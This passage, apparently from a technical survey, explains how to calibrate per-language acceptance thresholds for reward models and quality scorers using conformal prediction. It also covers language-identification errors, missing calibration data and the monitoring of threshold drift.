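| Tigrinya tweets, pooled | 81.2% | 83.2% | 37.6% | 10.5% |

In Oromo, the pooled threshold met the guarantee that at most 10 percent of tweets would get a wrong automatic label, but only because the system labelled so few tweets. Two thirds of the labels it assigned were wrong. With a separate threshold for each language, the system deferred 96.8 percent of Oromo tweets and 95.0 percent of Tigrinya tweets. This is safe, but it means the classifier is effectively useless in these languages.

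The separate Somali threshold was much stricter than the guarantee required, since only 3.2 percent of articles got a wrong automatic label. A threshold calibrated directly on wrong automatic labels could defer less than 42.9 percent of articles while keeping wrong automatic labels to 10 percent of all articles, though a larger share of the automatic labels would be wrong. In easy languages, separate thresholds may send articles to review needlessly. Bringing coverage in Nigerian Pidgin down from 96.4 to about 90 percent requires a higher probability for each label, so some articles probably end up with no label on the list and go to a person, even though the classifier's first choice was right.

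The guarantee failed when the calibration data differed from the test data. In the main experiment, Vangala and Vangala pooled the official development and test sets and split them at random, which ensures exchangeability. When they instead calibrated on the development sets and tested on the test sets, coverage for tweets dropped to 87.9 percent overall. With separate thresholds, it was 79.8 percent in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8 percent in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Coverage for news did not change. A separate threshold therefore gives little protection if the labelled Hindi responses come from a benchmark and the live ones from users.

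The deferral rates come from topic and sentiment classification, so they are weak evidence about reward models. The conformal calculation still applies because it uses only scores and labels. With reward models too, a good overall rate can hide large failures in single languages, though the causes partly differ. The pooled threshold failed mainly where the classifier was inaccurate, and for tweets the rank correlation between a language's accuracy and its deferral rate was −0.97. A reward model's scores can also be offset in a language, so a pooled threshold could fail there even if the model ranks responses well.

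### Translation scores by language pair

Zerva and Martins found similar gaps for a scorer closer to a reward model. They trained a COMET metric and gave each predicted rating an interval whose width depended on estimated uncertainty, aiming for 90 percent of intervals to contain the human rating. When they estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, only 24 percent of intervals contained the human rating before conformal calibration, and 90 percent did afterwards.

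That average covered 16 language pairs. With a single quantile for all of them, coverage ranged from 80.9 percent (Tamil to English) to 98.3 percent (English to Chinese). A separate quantile for each pair narrowed the range to 89.0–91.7 percent. The size of the original gap depended on the uncertainty estimate. When the metric predicted a variance along with each rating, much as URM-LLaMA does, coverage with a single quantile ranged from 86.2 to 94.3 percent.

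A developer could use these intervals as a filter, accepting a translation only if its whole interval lies above the required quality. A bad translation would then pass only if its interval missed the human rating, so at most 10 percent of all translations would be bad ones that pass. But the misses were concentrated among the worst translations. For those with very low human ratings, fewer than half of the dropout intervals contained the rating. Grouping translations by predicted quality helped only partly, because a new translation's true quality is unknown. A cutoff calibrated on bad translations avoids this problem by limiting the false-accept rate directly.

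*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) tested a related method on six language pairs and also found that it needs exchangeable data to work well.

### How many labels each language needs

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples that a developer might have drawn. With one particular sample, the true coverage can be higher or lower than the target. If scores have no ties, the variance of the true coverage is close to $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. For a 90 percent target, the standard deviation is

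$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{n+2}}$$

| Labels per language | Predicted standard deviation | Measured by Vangala and Vangala |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.064 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.030 | about 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.02 |

The measurements match the theory. Rounding $k$ up also explains why average coverage was slightly too high with 20 labels. It makes the rank 19 of 21, for an expected coverage of 90.5 percent, and the measured average was 90.4 percent.

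Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. This is reasonable for a 10 percent error limit if deviations of a few points are acceptable. But with 100 labels in each of 23 languages, about one language would have true coverage below 85 percent, and the developer would not know which.

Stricter limits need more data. With 100 examples and a 1 percent limit, the cutoff is the most extreme score in the sample. The true error rate averages 1 percent but exceeds 2 percent in 13 percent of samples. *ConformalGuard* reports the same problem in its experiments and recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples. With 1,000, the standard deviation of the error rate falls from about 1 percentage point to 0.3 percentage points.

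Only bad responses are used to calibrate a threshold that limits the false-accept rate. If 80 percent of Hindi responses are good, finding 100 bad ones takes about 500 labels. Labelling only low-scoring responses would save effort but break the guarantee, because the calibration data would leave out bad responses with high scores.

A developer who wants the limit to hold for the actual sample, not just on average, can set the cutoff at a higher-ranked score. Suppose the false-accept rate should be at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 100 bad responses, the cutoff must be the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. The average false-accept rate then falls to 2 percent, and the share of good responses that pass in language A drops from about 64 to 48 percent. With 1,000 bad responses, the cutoff is the 39th-highest score, and about 59 percent of good responses pass.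 This stronger guarantee requires at least 59 bad responses per language. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) derives a similar safety margin for thresholds that vary with the prompt, and this margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Limiting errors among accepted responses

High coverage does not ensure that most accepted items are good. Jin and Candès (2022) show this in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* with a search for molecules that act against HIV, in which only 3 percent of candidates are active. They calibrated a model to 90 percent coverage and selected every molecule whose list of possible labels contained only "active". About 80 percent of the selected molecules were inactive. At 99 percent coverage, more than 35 percent were still inactive. Most molecules had both labels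 on their lists, and such a list always includes the true label, so overall coverage stayed high despite the errors among the selected molecules.

Their solution is to choose the cutoff after seeing a whole batch of new items. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply it to the outputs of language models. For a new response with score $s$, they calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration responses scoring at least } s}{n+1}$$

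where $n$ counts all calibration responses, good and bad. The value is small if few bad responses score that high. They then sort the values of the $m$ new responses from lowest to highest and find the largest $k$ for which

$$\frac{m\,p_{(k)}}{k}\le\alpha$$

The $k$ responses with the lowest values pass. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once. The numerator estimates how many bad responses in the batch would pass, and the denominator is the total number that pass.

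Suppose a developer has 399 labelled Hindi responses for calibration and 200 new ones, and wants at most 10 percent of the accepted new responses to be bad. At one possible cutoff, seven bad calibration responses pass, so $p$ is $8/400$, or 2 percent, and about four of the 200 new responses should be bad but still pass. If 50 new responses pass in total, the estimated error rate is $4/50$, or 8 percent, which is acceptable. At a lower cutoff, 11 bad calibration responses and 55 new ones pass. The estimate is now $6/55$, or 10.9 percent, so this cutoff is too lenient.

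If the new responses and the calibration data are exchangeable, the share of bad responses among those accepted is at most $\alpha$ on average over many batches. A batch with no accepted responses counts as having no errors. The method suits training data, where a developer can wait for a batch. A chatbot that has to decide on each answer immediately has a batch size $m$ of 1, and the formula then limits only the share of all responses that are both bad and accepted.

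Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and chest X-ray reports, and error rates stayed at or below the target. For comparison, they asked the language model how likely its own answer was to be correct and accepted answers above a raw cutoff, such as 0.9 for a 10 percent error limit. The model was overconfident, so this cutoff let through too many errors. It also accepted fewer of the correct answers. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for good results with the tested method. Gui and colleagues used 70 percent of these examples to train a model that predicts which answers are correct, so a developer who already has a scorer might need fewer. Trivia answers counted as correct if their wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and this standard is more lenient and consistent than human ratings of quality.

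The scorer and the chatbot still determine how many answers pass. With a 5 percent limit, the method accepted about half of the correct answers from Llama 2 and almost none from OPT, an older and weaker model.

Small calibration sets are a particular problem for this method. The lowest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so with 100 labels and a 5 percent limit, the method accepts either at least a fifth of the batch or nothing. In a language with few labels and few good responses, it may accept nothing.

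The guarantee also has to apply separately to each language. If half of the responses in each of A and B are good, and the developer pools the two languages and limits errors among accepted responses to 10 percent overall, the common cutoff is about 0.97. The share of accepted responses that are bad is then 4.5 percent in A and 13.2 percent in B.

### Filtering claims within groups

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so some systems delete doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. To calibrate such a filter, the developer records the highest score of any false claim in each labelled answer and uses the conformal quantile of these scores as the cutoff. Deleting every claim that scores at or below the cutoff removes all false claims from a new answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

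*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tested this on 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5. The paper grouped the biographies by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had, and allowed up to three false claims per biography because the claim scores were not very accurate. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the page's popularity. The paper's method made the error rate nearly equal across groups by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. Similarly, separate thresholds in the African study deferred more Somali articles.

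The method can model the threshold as a sum of terms, such as one for Hindi and one for medicine, and fit the terms so that the target holds on average in each group. The fit minimizes the pinball loss, which for a 10 percent error limit adds 0.9 for each point a calibration score is above the threshold and 0.1 for each point it is below. The total is lowest when about 90 percent of scores are below the threshold. A labeled medical answer in Hindi helps fit both terms, so the method needs fewer labels than it would with a separate threshold for every combination. But the guarantee covers only Hindi as a whole and medicine as a whole, so Hindi medical answers could still have a higher error rate.

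A strict error limit can remove most of an answer when its claims are not reliable enough. Cherian and colleagues show an answer about the shingles vaccine that loses almost all its content at a 90 percent guarantee and almost none at 63 percent. They propose lowering the guarantee until enough of the answer remains, and telling the user the level used. Applied to each language, this method would give Somali speakers longer answers with a weaker guarantee. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that a variable error rate is unsuitable for medicine and law, where users need a fixed limit.

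They keep the limit fixed and set a separate threshold for each group. On medical questions with an 80 percent target, a single threshold left no false claims in 84 percent of low-risk answers but only 73 percent of high-risk ones. Their method brought these figures to 79 and 80 percent, and kept 71 percent of claims, up from 6 percent. Most of the gain in claims kept probably comes from better claim scores, which combine the judgments of three language models, and from a new way of calibrating whole answers, rather than from the separate thresholds.

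In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict a threshold from each prompt's embedding, without explicit groups. They divide each score by its predicted threshold and calibrate one cutoff for the rescaled scores. They note that the prediction could be subtracted instead, which would suit a language offset better. Such a system would need no language labels once deployed, but the conformal guarantee would hold only on average over all prompts. The error rate in Yoruba, for example, could exceed the limit if the network predicted poorly for that language.

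Separate thresholds also fail if the calibration data within each group are easier than the live traffic. When Noh and colleagues deliberately calibrated on easier medical questions than they tested on, coverage in the three risk groups was between 65 and 77 percent, below the 80 percent target. Resampling the calibration data to resemble the test questions brought coverage to between 75 and 84 percent, although it fell from 77 to 75 percent in the high-risk group.

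## Keeping per-language thresholds valid in use

To apply a per-language threshold, a system has to identify the language of each response and have a threshold for that language. The threshold stays valid only while live traffic resembles the data the developer calibrated it on. But software often misidentifies the language of informal text, many languages have no calibration data, and thresholds go out of date.

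### How often language identification fails

Language identifiers are small classifiers that take a text and return a language, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 373,230 lines of web text that native speakers had labelled, covering 109 language varieties. GlotLID, a widely used identifier, averaged an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. CLD2, an older identifier from Google, averaged 79.3 on the web text, but it covers 68 of the languages and GlotLID covers 96.

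These averages give every language the same weight, so a service whose users mostly write in widely used languages will see fewer errors than they suggest. GlotLID averaged 91.6 on 76 languages that most of the identifiers support, with all test sets combined. Replacing the identifier with a large language model would not easily reduce errors. On a smaller sample, GPT-5 scored 91.8 in those 76 languages and 66.6 in African languages, compared with 93.5 and 90.6 for GlotLID.

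Languages are harder to identify in informal text. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, report that GlotLID's average fell from 93.3 on clean sentences to 71.8 on tweets, although the tweets cover only eight languages. The CommonLID team removed lines shorter than ten characters, so its results don't cover the shortest messages.

*CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects short sentences that are valid in two related languages, with an average length of six to eight words. The language identifier GlotLID labeled 83 percent of the sentences valid in both Czech and Slovak as Czech, and 97 percent of those valid in both Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese. A short message from a Slovak user will therefore often get the Czech cutoff.

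Longer texts do not always solve this. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested their identifier on the collected tweets of about 120 users. It recognised 76 percent of the Bosnian users and 31 percent of the Serbian users, but only 37 percent of the users it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian.

Even an identifier that is rarely wrong can also mislabel many of the texts it assigns to a rare language. Suppose 0.1 percent of a service's texts are in Yoruba, and the identifier mistakes 0.1 percent of all other texts for Yoruba. Even if it finds every Yoruba text, about half of the texts it labels Yoruba are in another language. Fedorova and colleagues cite an identifier that had a median F1 of 98 on benchmark data but produced web collections with a median precision of 5 percent.

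### What a wrong label costs

A wrong language label matters only if the two languages have different cutoffs. In the running example, the cutoffs for an 80 percent chance of a good response are 0.69 in language A and 1.49 in language B. A bad response in B passes 4.5 percent of the time with B's cutoff and 18.7 percent of the time with A's. If the language identifier labels a fifth of B's responses as A, the false-accept rate in B rises to 7.4 percent. If it labels good responses in A as B, only 31 percent of them pass, compared with 62 percent with A's cutoff.

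If an identifier cannot separate two languages, the developer can give them a single cutoff. Fedorova and colleagues similarly merged eight Arabic dialects into one label. The developer can also group the calibration data by the identifier's label instead of the true language. An error limit then holds for all responses labelled Bosnian as a group, including mislabelled Serbian ones, but not for the Serbian ones separately.

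A better identifier may also be achievable. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) reports 97 percent average accuracy across six closely related varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, on text like the training data. Adding a new language may require few labelled examples. The method proposed in *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reached 69 percent accuracy with five labelled samples per language and 93 percent with 50.

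### When the label is uncertain

Suppose a text scores 1.2, and the language identifier gives a 60 percent probability to language A and 40 percent to B. The simplest rule is to use the cutoff for the more likely language. The text passes because 1.2 is above A's cutoff of 0.69, but this rule ignores the 40 percent chance that the correct cutoff is B's, which is 1.49.

A second rule weights each language's calibrated probability by the identifier's confidence. A score of 1.2 means a 91.7 percent chance of a good response in A and a 69.0 percent chance in B, so the weighted probability is

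$$0.6\times 0.917+0.4\times 0.690=0.826$$

This is above 0.8, so the text passes. A score of 1.2 is slightly more common in B, so it is also weak evidence about the language, but including that evidence only lowers the result from 83 to 82 percent.

A stricter rule accepts a text only if its score reaches the cutoff for every plausible language, for example every language with at least 5 percent confidence. The text then fails because 1.2 is below 1.49. Alternatively, the system can send a text to a human reviewer whenever the plausible cutoffs lead to different decisions. The table shows the results for three scores, all with 60 percent confidence in A.

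| Rule | Score 0.8 | Score 1.2 | Score 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of the most likely language | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Weighted probability of at least 80% | Reject (70%) | Accept (83%) | Accept (91%) |
| Every plausible cutoff | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Review if the cutoffs disagree | Review | Review | Accept |

Weighting has the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are accurate and errors are equally serious in both languages. At this level of confidence, it gives a cutoff of about 1.11. The strict rule suits safety filters better, because a bad response passes only if it would also have passed with the correct label, provided the correct language is among the plausible ones. However, it rejects half of the good responses in A that would normally pass. Review avoids these rejections, and reviewers would see only the uncertain texts that score between the two cutoffs,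 which are 17 percent of the uncertain texts in A and 19 percent in B.

Weighting also requires the language identifier's confidence to be reliable. *GlotLID* (2023) reports that its identifier's confidence is close to calibrated on its own test set, except at some low values. But low values are the ones that matter for weighting, and calibration may be worse on informal text.

Some identifiers, such as the method by Meister and colleagues, also treat all languages as equally likely beforehand, however common each one is. If only 10 percent of the traffic in these two languages is in A, the odds of 60 to 40 become 6 to 36, so the chance that the text is in A is 14 percent. The weighted probability then falls to 72 percent, and the text fails.

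Like a preference score, the language identifier's confidence can have a different scale in each language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for collecting web text, therefore replaces a single confidence cutoff with one per language. Each cutoff is the language's median confidence minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For example, a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a cutoff of 0.75.

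### Mixed-language and wrong-language text

Weighting assumes that a text is in one language and that the system is unsure which. When a text mixes two languages, 60 percent confidence in language A no longer measures the chance that A's cutoff is right. Language identifiers also rarely detect both languages. In tests by Ojo and colleagues, the identifiers did so in at most 16 percent of mixed texts, and in almost none for most language pairs.

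Misidentifying a text's language can considerably change how often it is accepted. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, misidentified mixed-language text passed 75 percent of the time instead of the intended 50 percent.

Requiring a response to meet the cutoff for every plausible language helps with mixed-language text only if the language identifier lists both languages. A safety filter can avoid relying on the identifier by applying the highest cutoff to all text, but it then rejects many more good responses in languages with lower scores. Even the highest cutoff may not be strict enough, because a scorer's offset on mixed text need not lie between its offsets on the two languages. If mixed text is common in a service, the developer should label a sample of it and calibrate it as a separate group.

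A response can also be entirely in the wrong language. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the metric to score Ukrainian translations in place of Russian ones. The average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797, while unrelated Russian sentences averaged 0.463. Many Ukrainian translations could therefore pass a cutoff set for Russian. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier first and giving any translation in an unexpected language a score of 0.

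### Languages without calibration data

A developer can borrow a threshold from another language, and English is the obvious choice because it has the most labels. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested this with 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which category a request belongs to. They set each model's threshold so that 95 percent of the accepted English answers were correct. With the same thresholds, an average of 92.6 percent of accepted answers were correct in 13 other languages, and 90.0 percent were correct in Tamil, which is twice the intended error rate.

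On held-out items, 50 local labels per language raised average accuracy from 92.5 to 93.7 percent, about halfway to the 95 percent target, and 200 labels raised it to 94.7 percent. Restoring 95 percent accuracy also meant accepting fewer answers, with 60 percent accepted in Tamil compared with 85 percent in English.

Calibrating on several languages together may work better than calibrating on English alone. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) found that a temperature fitted to 3,000 sentences in seven languages worked better than one fitted to 10,600 English sentences. It also improved calibration in two languages outside the seven, Swahili and Korean. However, the models were older, and a temperature cannot remove an offset in the scores.

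The evidence for using a related language is mixed. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answers in French were correct, then applied it to other languages. With Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers equally well in Spanish and French, but its calibration error was 20 percent in Spanish and 12 percent in French. Across languages, the ability to separate answers declined with linguistic distance, but calibration did not follow that pattern. The paper links calibration errors to differences in how often the model answers correctly. That cannot explain the Spanish result, because Qwen's accuracy was 18 percent in both languages.

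The test by Zhou and colleagues offers some support for borrowing a preference-score threshold from a related language. Italian, French and Spanish tended to get low scores, and Hebrew and Arabic high ones. But related languages often also share a script or have similar amounts of web text, and nobody seems to have tested borrowed thresholds for reward models directly. Related languages can also have different base rates. If a reliable translator is available, parallel items are a better guide to the offset than language family.

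For a language without labels, a conservative default is the highest cutoff among the calibrated languages. If the new language were drawn at random from the same pool as 22 calibrated ones, the chance that its correct cutoff exceeded all of theirs would be 1 in 23, or about 4 percent. The actual risk is probably higher, because languages without labels tend to have little web text, and such languages often get higher scores. A strict cutoff also fails if the scorer works poorly in the language, because high scores then carry little information. An ordinary pooled threshold is riskier still. Vangala and Vangala found that with such a threshold, only about a third of the automatic labels for Oromo and Tigrinya were correct.

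Sending every response to review is the safest option if qualified reviewers exist. Each reviewer's decision provides a label, and because reviewers see all responses, the labels are a fair sample of the traffic. Yao and colleagues calibrated conformal thresholds with only 75 labelled requests per language, and coverage averaged at least 91 percent in each of 51 languages, against a target of 90 percent. A developer could start with full review, switch to a cautious cutoff after 50 to 100 labels, and relax it as more arrive.

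### What makes a threshold go out of date

A new version of the scorer can change its scale differently in each language. Zouhar and colleagues ran the same COMET model on the same translations with two versions of the surrounding software. With the newer version, the average score rose from 0.796 to 0.837 for English to German and fell from 0.911 to 0.862 for English to Chinese. Cutoffs set with the older version would have become more lenient for German and stricter for Chinese.

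Changing one language's training data can also shift another language's scores after retraining. When the team removed the lowest-rated quarter of English-to-Chinese translations from the training data, the average score on the same test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789 for Chinese and from 0.770 to 0.783 for German, whose training data were unchanged.

A new threshold cannot make up for a change that makes the model rank systems less like people do. Storing COMET's numbers with 8-bit precision, which saves memory, raised its average English-to-Chinese score from 0.842 to 0.881. It also lowered the share of system pairs that COMET ranked as people did from 93 to 61 percent. With 16-bit precision, the results were practically unchanged.

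A new version of the chatbot can make a cutoff wrong even if the scorer stays the same. If the share of good responses in language A falls from 50 to 30 percent, a response at the old cutoff of 0.69 has a 63 percent chance of being good instead of 80 percent. A cutoff set to limit the false-accept rate doesn't depend on the share of good responses, but it fails if the new chatbot's bad responses score higher. If their average score rises from −1 to −0.5, a cutoff meant to accept 5 percent of them accepts about 13 percent. This risk is greater if the developer trained the chatbot with the same scorer, because the training rewards anything that raises the score.

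A language's average offset depends on the mix of prompts because offsets vary by prompt type. Suppose the offset is 0.4 on reasoning prompts and 1.0 on chat prompts. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.7, but if chat grows to 80 percent of the traffic, the average rises to 0.88. Changes in this mix also affect conformal thresholds, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes.

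### A monitoring routine

1. **Every week, record the acceptance rate in each language.** With 1,000 responses and an acceptance rate of 33 percent, the standard error is 1.5 points. An alarm at three standard errors, or 4.5 points, would go off by chance about three times a year across 23 languages. An alarm at two standard errors would go off about once a week. The developer should also track each language's share of the traffic, because a sudden jump may mean that the identifier has changed.
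2. **At every update, rescore a fixed set of parallel items.** This includes updates to the software and to an LLM judge's prompt. The texts stay the same, so any consistent change comes from the scorer. For a scorer that another company hosts, weekly rescoring is safer, because the company may change it without notice.
3. **Every month, label about 50 random responses near each cutoff.** In language A, about 80 percent of the responses within 0.25 of the cutoff should be good. With 50 labels, the standard error is about 6 points, so a drop to 63 percent would be clear but a drop to 75 percent would not. The sample should include rejected responses, since labels for accepted ones alone cannot show how many good responses the filter blocks. For a limit on the false-accept rate, the developer also needs a random sample of all responses, because bad ones can score far above the cutoff.

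Human translations are preferable for the parallel set. Du and colleagues tested their models on the same items translated by humans and by an LLM. The models were more accurate on the LLM's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On a reading test, the gap between Tamil and English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the LLM's. If preference scores behave similarly, an LLM-translated set could make the differences between languages look too small.

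The three measurements together help to identify the cause of a change:

| Acceptance rate | Scores on parallel items | Share of good responses near the cutoff | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Not yet known | The scorer changed | Shift each cutoff by the change in its language, then check with labels |
| Changed | Same | As expected | The mix of easy and hard prompts changed, but scores kept their meaning | Keep the cutoff |
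| Changed | Same | Too low | A new chatbot or prompt mix changed what a score means | Recalibrate with new labels |
| Same | Same | Too low | Raters became stricter, or two changes cancelled out | Have the raters score earlier items again |
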